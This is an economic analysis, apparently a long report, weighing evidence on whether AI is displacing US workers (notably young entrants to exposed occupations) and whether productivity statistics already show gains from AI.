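| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

The first two rows show no sign of widespread displacement. The study's headline figure, a 19 percent shortfall in employment among exposed young workers, comes from the fourth and fifth rows. Their employment would have grown from 100 to 110 if it had kept pace with that of other people their age, but it fell to 89. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened.

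A gap of 19 percent can arise from young people moving out of exposed occupations into others, so it does not mean that 19 percent of them are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second. The first group is now 18 percent smaller than the second (90 people against 110), although all 200 still have jobs. Much of the real gap could have arisen this way, since total employment at these ages fell by only 2 percent. But employment grew in every older age group, so young people did lose ground overall.

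Hiring explains the gap, because the rates at which young workers are hired into the most and least exposed occupations have diverged since 2022. Over the same period, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this decline was no smaller where exposure to AI is highest than where it is lowest.

The way people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by whether the person hands over a task or works on it with the chatbot. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Collaborative use was not linked to job losses. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, though the usage data come only from Claude users.

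Base pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up a larger part of pay in many exposed jobs.

### Doubts about the payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, and they discuss several reasons for caution. One is that exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in these occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020. It has since lost about 30 points. They answer that the first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by late 2022, and that a return to normal would have stopped there.

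Other research makes this answer less conclusive. Nemecek describes an analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, which found that people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were already entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. Whatever started that decline may have continued after 2022.

Education is a bigger problem. The next table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

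| Adjustment | Gap in growth, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the last two estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero. If something else has hurt graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, the adjusted figures are more accurate. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the least exposed fifth includes no occupations where more than 35 percent of workers have degrees. Still, in occupations where few workers have degrees, employment of young people fell where exposure was high and grew where it was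 low.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) object that a general hiring freeze can look like a decline specific to beginners' jobs. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and goes a year without hiring or dismissing anyone, it ends the year with no 22-year-olds. Its 22–25 group has shrunk by a quarter, while the older groups are the same size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that hiring of exposed young workers fell by more than this effect would produce. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't explain why hiring slowed most in exposed occupations.

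The pattern is also much weaker in the American Community Survey, a large household survey. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference, since the gap in the raw responses is 4.7 points. ADP's clients are also larger than the typical American firm, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to small or new companies outside its sample.

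Earlier versions of the study emphasized a different estimate, a 13 percent decline after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. The researchers acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that such estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices since the researchers improved their data. They say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

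### What other studies find

Three regional Federal Reserve banks have studied similar questions with other data, and none found that layoffs were the main cause. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster. The Dallas Fed traced lower employment among exposed young workers mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the labor force, as many graduates do.

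Experienced workers may be more vulnerable than the ADP figures suggest. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found that the chance of finding a job fell most for people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations. A 45-year-old accountant may be no more likely to lose a job than before, but may take longer to find another. However, less exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall in job finding since mid-2023, so AI cannot be the only cause.

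Some of those who did find work seem to have taken worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most AI-exposed new graduates. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Avent described this sort of move into less productive work.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in unemployment figures for June to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking did not change the result. The two findings are compatible if exposed graduates are taking lower-paid jobs,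 or if the losses affect too few fields of study to move the average for all graduates. But the result is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in graduate employment.

The Budget Lab at Yale University studies whether the mix of occupations across the whole workforce is changing unusually fast. Its first analysis, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found a largely stable labor market. The latest, from October 14, 2026, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against mass displacement. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their jobs would barely alter the national mix.

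Evidence from abroad is also mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total headcount, which resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in occupations with little exposure.

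AI's effects could also show up in wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and found weaker real wage growth where people used AI heavily but no detectable effect on employment. This is almost the reverse of the ADP result. The losses were largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, who are not usually considered the most at risk from chatbots, so something other than AI may explain them.

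### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a larger estimate in November 2026. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have had 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. The two organizations concluded that the gap of 1.5 million came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

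That figure depends on assuming the old trend would have continued. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This decline is harder to dismiss than the gap, but it doesn't show the cause either. The report says higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. If companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, white-collar employment was near its peak when the count began in early 2023.

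The report also found that entry-level jobs made up a smaller share of postings in industries that use AI widely. In the year to June 2026, the share in those industries was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. This fits the payroll study, but the decline is modest compared with the claim that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs.

### Few layoffs and little hiring

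Layoffs are rare across the economy. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1 percent of payrolls, and hired 5.4 million, according to Lichtenberg. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports a later weekly figure of 181,000, the lowest since 1969.

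These figures are evidence against a wave of layoffs from any cause, but they are a poor measure of hiring. A graduate who has never had a job generally can't claim unemployment benefits, so claims could stay at a record low even if companies stopped hiring beginners.

The U.S. economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports these figures and attributes the loss to high interest rates and inflation. The average monthly gain over the previous year was 67,000, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because 178,000 people left the labor force, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

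November's job loss alone proves little about whether AI is displacing workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) first reported a gain of 165,000 jobs for October, and a month later the agency cut its September and October figures by a combined 78,000. A revision of that size could easily turn November's loss into a gain. November's weakness was also spread across every major industry, whereas AI should hit some much harder than others.

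### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas are erratic. They fell to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November, or 28 percent of all cuts announced that month, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total for the first eleven months of 2026 was 142,393, up from nearly 55,000 a year earlier.

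Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 percent over the same period, to 692,510. AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 5 to 21 percent. But employers lay off far more people than they announce. At September's pace, they would lay off about 17.6 million people in eleven months, and the cuts attributed to AI would be less than 1 percent of those layoffs.

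One company may account for much of November's jump. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said that month it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply workforce by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio's total rose from 1,380 to 15,790. If Challenger attributed the Procter & Gamble plan to AI, the company has up to four years to make most of the month's AI layoffs. It may make some of these cuts by not replacing people who retire.

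Announcements can also overstate displacement, since companies may blame AI for cuts made for other reasons. But the counts exclude hiring freezes, unfilled vacancies and small firms that shrink without announcing it. Goldman's June estimate of AI's drag on job growth was at least twice its monthly average of layoffs attributed to AI.

AI has also created jobs, mostly in construction. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that construction work linked to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in the early June version. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this estimate would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure counts announcements rather than changes in employment. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and few of them will go to laid-off marketing assistants. While they last, they make total employment look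 healthier than it will once companies stop building.

### How much displacement is established

The evidence is strongest for reduced hiring. Payroll records, household surveys and job postings all suggest that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, though the size of the effect varies greatly. There is little evidence of unusual layoffs. One exception, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, is a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers. The evidence that workers are moving into worse jobs is promising but limited, and studies of pay contradict each other.

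Young people in the two most exposed fifths of occupations made up less than 6 percent of the ADP sample in 2022. A gap of 21 percentage points in their employment growth therefore represents, roughly, at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample, even if AI caused the entire gap and nobody moved to a less exposed occupation. The gap in the American Community Survey was about a sixth as large, which would reduce the estimate to 0.2 percent, or about 300,000 jobs nationwide.

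How much of this is due to AI is unknown. As in Denmark, employers may be holding back in anticipation of AI or for unrelated reasons.

Displacement on this scale would be hard to see in productivity statistics. If output stayed the same, losing 1.2 percent of hours over three and a half years would raise growth in output per hour by about a third of a percentage point a year. Losing 0.2 percent would raise it by less than a tenth of a point. The true effect could be smaller, because beginners generally produce less than their colleagues.

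## Whether US productivity statistics already show AI

American labor productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and the largest gains are in industries that use AI heavily. Economists disagree about how much of the faster growth is due to AI, partly because it began before many firms were using AI. Revisions have also changed the official figures a good deal.

### The latest figures

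The table shows revised Bureau of Labor Statistics data for nonfarm businesses. The revision raised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6 to 4.9 percent.

| | Third quarter, annual rate | Over the year | Per year since late 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Hours worked | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Output per hour | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

Hours were flat in the quarter and slightly higher than a year earlier, so productivity rose because businesses produced more, not because they used less labor. The revision also came almost entirely from output growth, which the Bureau raised by 1.2 percentage points while lowering growth in hours by 0.1. The revision raised growth over the year from 2.1 to 2.4 percent.

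US productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of 2007–19 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. AI may have helped end the slow period, but growth could have returned to its postwar average without a new technology.

Workers received 52.7 percent of output as pay in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was already at a record low in the second quarter, when it was first estimated at 52.9 percent (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Over the past year, hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Nonfinancial corporations earned 18.7 percent more profit per unit of output.

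Measured productivity has risen, but most of the gain has gone to business owners. We would expect this if software were replacing workers, but it also happens when companies raise prices faster than wages. The labor share alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

### Total factor productivity

The annual figures for total factor productivity (TFP) are less encouraging. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published in March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divided labor productivity growth into three parts, which do not add up exactly because of rounding.

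| Percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in the makeup of the workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labor productivity growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell by almost half in 2025, although more companies used AI. One year is too short to establish a trend, and TFP still grew faster in 2019–25 (1.0 percent a year) than in 2007–19 (0.6 percent).

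The second row helps check whether productivity has risen merely because firms hire fewer beginners. If that were the reason, changes in the workforce should be contributing much more than before, but their contribution rose by only 0.1 points in 2025. However, the Bureau averages these data over three years, so a recent change would show up only gradually.

Total factor productivity (TFP) rose in 7 of 19 major US industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to a Targeted News Service report on figures published in November 2026. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported increases in 13 of 21 industries, led by retail and farming. Neither year's results suggest that AI is raising efficiency across the economy, and none of the leading industries is among the heaviest users of AI.

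Weak growth in total factor productivity (TFP) does not rule out a later gain. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Federal Reserve researchers have noted that labor productivity is again growing faster than TFP, as it did from about mid-1996. The full benefits of the internet then took several more years to appear in the data.

### Brynjolfsson's claim and the revisions to 2025

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, a figure that depended on a revision to the jobs data. The journalist Jason Ma (2026) explains in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of US jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. Brynjolfsson concluded that the J-curve's investment phase was giving way to a "harvest phase".

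The difference of 403,000 is about 0.25 percent of American jobs, so if output is unchanged, the revision alone raises productivity growth over the year by about a quarter of a percentage point. The revision is also about twice the number of layoffs that Goldman Sachs attributes to AI over three and a half years.

The revision changed only the estimates of jobs and productivity. In January, they showed modest job growth and unremarkable productivity for the year. A month later, they showed almost no job growth and better productivity for the same year. A study that relies on the figures available at the time can therefore get the order of job losses and productivity gains wrong.

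Revisions to output then weakened Brynjolfsson's argument. When he wrote, forecasters' running estimates put GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 3.7 percent. The official figure is now 0.2 percent, according to a chart in Courtenay Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). A partial federal shutdown that fall lowered GDP but doesn't count in business productivity. Even so, within weeks the Bureau cut its estimate of productivity growth in the quarter from 2.8 percent, as reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, to 1.8 percent, because it had overestimated business output.

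Productivity grew 2.1 percent in 2025 as a whole, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, it grew 2.5 percent. Both figures are below Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent but well above the 1.4 percent he gave as the average of the past decade. He had said that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth. The 2.4 percent growth over the latest year is in line with his view, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason.

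The revised jobs figures may be wrong too. The Bureau corrects its payroll survey against state unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. *Q1 2026*, a commentary on the productivity figures, notes that employers may include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they give the survey but leave them out of the insurance records. The correction would then remove people who are still working. Productivity would look too high because GDP would still include their output, but total hours would no longer include their work. This would distort productivity growth, and not just its level, only if the number of missing workers had increased, which *Q1 2026* suggests may have happened in 2024 and 2025.

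The economist Torsten Slok of Apollo reached the opposite conclusion to Brynjolfsson in the same week. He wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and found no sign of it in employment, productivity, inflation or the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. He said a J-curve might or might not be delaying the effect. Slok was probably right that nobody could identify AI's effect in the national totals, but AI could still have contributed to the productivity growth that Brynjolfsson described.

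A later Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls also found no productivity gain from AI in the official data, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*.

### How data centers raise output before anyone uses them

Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it ever proves useful. Statisticians add up GDP from what people and organizations buy:

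GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

They subtract imports because consumer spending, investment and the other items include goods made abroad. Take a data center that costs $1 billion, of which $600 million pays for imported servers and $400 million for American construction, wiring and software. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $600 million, so GDP rises by $400 million. (These amounts are invented.)

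Whether the project also raises labor productivity depends on how many people it employs. If 2,000 people work on it for a year, each produces $200,000 of output, about the American average, so national output per worker does not change. If 1,000 people can do the same work, the average rises slightly. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, an investment commentary, argues that AI investment has made productivity look better in this way because it needs little labor. That is plausible for software, but less so for the buildings, which have created many construction jobs.

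AI hardware investment is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP, according to Goldman figures reported by Lichtenberg. Much of this hardware is imported. If it had all been made in the US, the increase would have added about half a percentage point a year to GDP growth.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first GDP estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent. A month later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because of higher investment and consumer spending. Brown attributed part of the upgrade to the AI buildout.

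The economist Menzie Chinn looked at imports as well, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). After statisticians raised their estimates of both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, the two largely canceled out, because they were about equal in size and imports are subtracted when calculating GDP growth. Chinn's comparison leaves out building data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic work, so AI investment probably still added something to growth.

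*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) gives a broader estimate, made for the Federal Reserve, that includes data centers, power facilities, software and computers. It finds a meaningful contribution to growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026, but the contribution varied a lot because companies imported far more equipment in some quarters than in others. One strong quarter of GDP growth could therefore reflect the timing of equipment deliveries more than the effects of using AI.

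Once a data center is running, it counts as capital, and more capital per hour worked should raise labor productivity. There was little sign of this by 2025. Capital grew by 2.7 percent that year, the same as in 2024, and contributed slightly less to labor productivity than before. The 2025 figure is preliminary, though, and is based on six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90.

### Gains in a few industries

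If using AI raises productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most. Eric Basmajian of the research firm EPB Research compared output per worker in information, finance and professional services with that in the rest of the private economy. His results are in Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026).

| | Growth per year, 2005–22 | Growth per year since the end of 2022 |
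|---|---|---|
| Information, finance and professional services | 2.2% | About 5% |
| Rest of the private economy | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The three industries account for about 15 percent of jobs and a quarter of private output. Weighted by output, they would contribute roughly two thirds of the improvement.

The information industry, which includes software, telecommunications and data processing, stands out. Its output grew by 35 percent between late 2022 and mid-2026 while its employment fell by 10 percent, so output per job rose by 50 percent. These figures fit the argument that job losses and productivity gains must appear together, but most of the gain came from higher output. Even with no job losses, output per job would have risen by 35 percent. Some of the extra output is presumably AI itself, since the industry can include companies that sell AI models and the computing power to run them.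 Its strong growth may therefore reflect sales of AI rather than the benefits to businesses that buy it.

Goldman Sachs economists reported a similar pattern in employment in October 2026. They found that service and other nonmanufacturing industries that used more AI had weaker job growth and higher unemployment, and that the relationship was unlikely to be due to chance. They did not show that AI was the cause. The end of the pandemic hiring boom would also have reduced employment at technology companies, which use a lot of AI.

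Chad Syverson tested the link with productivity more formally in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. For each sector, he calculated:

contribution to national productivity growth = sector's productivity growth × its share of hours worked

He then compared the change in each sector's contribution between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms, weighted by employment, that used AI in 2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It was weak mainly because retail productivity accelerated sharply even though few retailers use AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warned against relying on that result because it means dropping an inconvenient case from a small sample.

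His later period also begins three years before ChatGPT appeared, so a sector whose productivity rose in 2021 because customers moved online would count as evidence that AI raises productivity if the sector adopted AI in 2025.

In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that adopted more AI, but that adoption explained little of the national improvement. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in sectors highly exposed to AI, but that the trends in high-, medium- and low-exposure sectors had been fairly steady over time. A widening gap between the sectors' growth rates would have been better evidence of an effect from AI.

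Wholesale and retail trade show that hours can fall while output grows without much help from AI. In 2025, productivity rose by 4.4 percent in wholesale trade and 2.9 percent in retail, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Releases*, as both sectors produced more with fewer hours of work. A researcher might easily have credited AI if the same numbers had come from software companies.

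### Other explanations

The timing suggests that something other than AI started the faster productivity growth. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. More people were changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic ended, which can raise productivity by moving workers to companies that make better use of them. Syverson thinks AI may have begun to contribute since then, and that this becomes more likely the longer the growth continues at this pace.

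Remote work is another possible explanation for faster productivity growth. It spread in 2020 and may have helped companies hire people better suited to their jobs and spend less on offices. It is also most common in information, finance and professional services, the industries that use the most AI, so comparing industries can't easily separate its effect from AI's.

How much people use AI at work limits how much it could have raised productivity. By mid-2025, 5.7 percent of work hours involved generative AI, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The article also cites an experiment in which AI made consultants 12 to 25 percent more productive. If AI raised output by 25 percent in every hour it was used, total output would be 1.4 percent higher. Spread over the two and a half years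 since ChatGPT's launch, that is about half a percentage point a year. With a 12 percent gain, it is about a quarter of a point. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported a much smaller effect, equivalent to about 0.1 points a year.

Syverson puts the total rise in annual productivity growth at 0.7 percentage points, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. AI could therefore explain between a seventh and around three quarters of it. The upper figure is unlikely, because it assumes that workers turned all the time they saved into extra output.

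Workers in other countries can use the same chatbots, but a *Financial Times* analysis by John Burn-Murdoch, also described by Human Resources Director, found hardly any rise in productivity growth in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. If using AI were the main cause of the American improvement, productivity growth should have risen somewhat in those places too, particularly in Britain, where executives report about the same gain from AI as American executives do. The contrast fits better with an American technology industry that is selling more with fewer staff. Some of those sales are AI services for foreign customers, so part of the value of AI used in Europe would appear in American output.

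### How much displacement the statistics could detect

Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI covers 42 months, an average of about 15,000 a quarter. The revision to productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.3 percentage points at an annual rate, so it changed that quarter's output per hour by about 0.3 percent. The table compares the two on the same basis, assuming that employers lost no output and that the laid-off workers did not find other jobs.

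| | Effect on output per hour in one quarter | As an annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI, average pace | 0.01% | 0.04 points |
| Goldman's June estimate of AI's drag on jobs, 11,000 a month | 0.02% | 0.08 points |
| Revision to third-quarter productivity | 0.3% | 1.3 points |

The revision was about 35 times the effect of the layoffs. Even if employers had made all 208,000 cuts in a single quarter, output per hour would have risen by 0.13 percent, less than half the revision.

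Growth over a full year is more reliable, but the Bureau has recently revised that by about 0.3 points as well. AI would have to displace about 480,000 people in one year to change growth by that much. Growth also normally varies by more than that from year to year. It slowed by 0.8 points between 2024 and 2025, and 1.3 million people losing their jobs with no loss of output would have changed it by the same amount. Displacement of a few hundred thousand people a year could therefore continue for some time without being detectable in the productivity figures.

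Several years of data can rule out job replacement as the main source of the productivity improvement. If employers had achieved the whole improvement of 0.7 points a year since mid-2022 by replacing workers and producing the same amount without them, about 1.1 million people would have lost their jobs each year, or roughly 4.5 million in four years. That would have added more than 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate unless most of them stopped looking for work, but the rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

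Faster productivity growth has nevertheless weakened one argument against displacement. When output per hour was barely growing, Baker and Oxford Economics could argue that AI was not replacing workers on a large scale. Productivity growth of 2.4 percent a year is consistent with substantial job losses, but only employment data can show whether they have happened.

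## What the order of events means for forecasters

To judge whether job losses or productivity gains will come first, forecasters need observations on which the three views differ. The table shows what each view implies for the next few years in a country that produces much of its own AI, such as the United States.

| | Job losses come first | The two come together | Job losses come late or stay small | Does it separate the views? |
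|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Weakens early, where managers expect AI to take over | Weakens as AI takes over the work | Holds up, or weakens for other reasons | Only alongside output per hour |
| Layoffs | Start early, and some firms rehire | Rise with output per hour | Stay low until a recession, or throughout | Yes, in a recession |
| Output per hour | Flat at first | Rises in step with lost hours | Rises while hours hold steady or grow | Yes, alongside hours worked |
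| TFP | Weak for years | Weak or strong | Rises, slowly if people supervise the AI | Weakly |
| AI spending | High before results appear | High or low | High or low | No |

The first column describes premature cuts and slow reorganization. So-so automation fits that column for TFP but not for output per hour.

Hours worked and output per hour are most useful together. Over the latest year, American output per hour grew while hours barely changed. This is evidence against large job losses without a productivity gain, but it fits both of the other views. If hours began falling by 1 or 2 percent a year and output per hour stalled, the case that job losses come first would be much stronger.

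AI spending is the least helpful in telling the three views apart, since all of them allow for a spending boom. *Productivity and Employment*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, estimates that investment in computers, software and research was adding about one percentage point to annual growth by early 2026, just short of the 1999 peak. That category includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

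A recession would be the best test of whether employers are delaying job cuts, but forecasters may wait a long time for one. In Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and thought a collapse in AI spending would be the likely cause. Such a recession would spoil the test because technology companies would dismiss programmers for lack of money, and employment would fall in occupations exposed to AI even if AI had replaced nobody. Employment in exposed occupations in other industries, such as claims clerks at insurers, would be better evidence.

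### Misreading flat productivity and weak hiring

AI could be displacing workers even if productivity is flat. A few hundred thousand Americans a year could lose work without visibly changing output per hour, and unmeasured investment or workers' moves into worse jobs could hide further losses. American productivity isn't flat at present, so forecasters are more likely to wrongly rule out displacement in Britain or continental Europe, where growth has hardly picked up and companies import much of their AI.

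Weak hiring in exposed occupations does not prove that AI is the cause. Brookings points out that these occupations may differ from others in how much employers overhired during the pandemic, how easily people can work from home, and how much they depend on immigrant workers. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and at about the time interest rates rose. The choice of measure also matters, because several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use of AI.

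Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a forecast:

probability afterward = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation, *a* is the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and *b* is the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is false. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and *p* is 30 percent in every row.

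| Hypothesis | Observation | *a* | *b* | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has displaced 0.5% of workers | Weak hiring in exposed occupations | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| AI has displaced 0.5% of workers | Flat output per hour | 45% | 50% | 28% |
| AI has displaced 10% of workers | Flat output per hour | 5% | 50% | 4% |

Weak hiring raises the probability of AI displacement by 14 points, but it is far from proof because high interest rates could easily have weakened hiring too. Flat productivity hardly changes the probability of small job losses but nearly rules out very large ones.

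Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice by treating weak hiring and higher output per hour as separate signs of AI. Weak hiring itself raises output per hour if output holds up.

### Whether past delays are a guide

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with accurate track records and members of the public about AI and the American economy. Economists' most common reason for expecting powerful AI to raise growth only modestly was slow and uneven adoption. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity.

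Those delays had several causes, one of which has almost disappeared with AI. Many factories had to wait for cheap electricity, whereas an office with an internet connection can start using AI today. AI has reached more people in its first years than personal computers or the internet did in theirs.

The share of work done with AI is growing at a more ordinary pace. People used AI in 5.7 percent of American work hours in mid-2025, and experts cited by Money and Banking expect roughly 18 percent by 2030, an increase of two to three percentage points a year. Electric motors' share of factory power grew by a little over two points a year from 1899 to 1909 and by almost three in the next decade. The two measures are only loosely comparable, but they give no reason to expect AI to transform workplaces several times faster than electricity did. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo,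 Crane and colleagues, 2026) also found that adoption was growing rapidly, although most firms used AI lightly or not at all. According to Brookings, the mix of occupations has changed about as quickly in the past three years as it did after 1984, when commercial computing took off, and after 1996, when the commercial internet did.

AI's abilities have grown far faster. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best score 13 months earlier.

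Companies are unlikely to reorganize sixteen times faster. AI can help tidy records and write procedures, but people still have to agree on who is responsible for what, test the new process and renegotiate contracts. Rapid progress in AI may even prolong the work, because a company that designed a process in late 2025 around agents that failed on 39 projects out of 40 would probably want a different process a year later.

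Hiring can respond to AI long before firms reorganize around it, because a manager needs only a forecast to cancel next year's graduate intake. If AI keeps improving quickly while reorganization takes as long as it has in the past, job losses are more likely to come before the productivity gain. Freelance work may be an exception. A client can give a self-contained project to an agent without reorganizing anything, so the freelancer would lose the work at the same time as the client saves money, much as job losses and savings came together when telephone exchanges switched to dialing.

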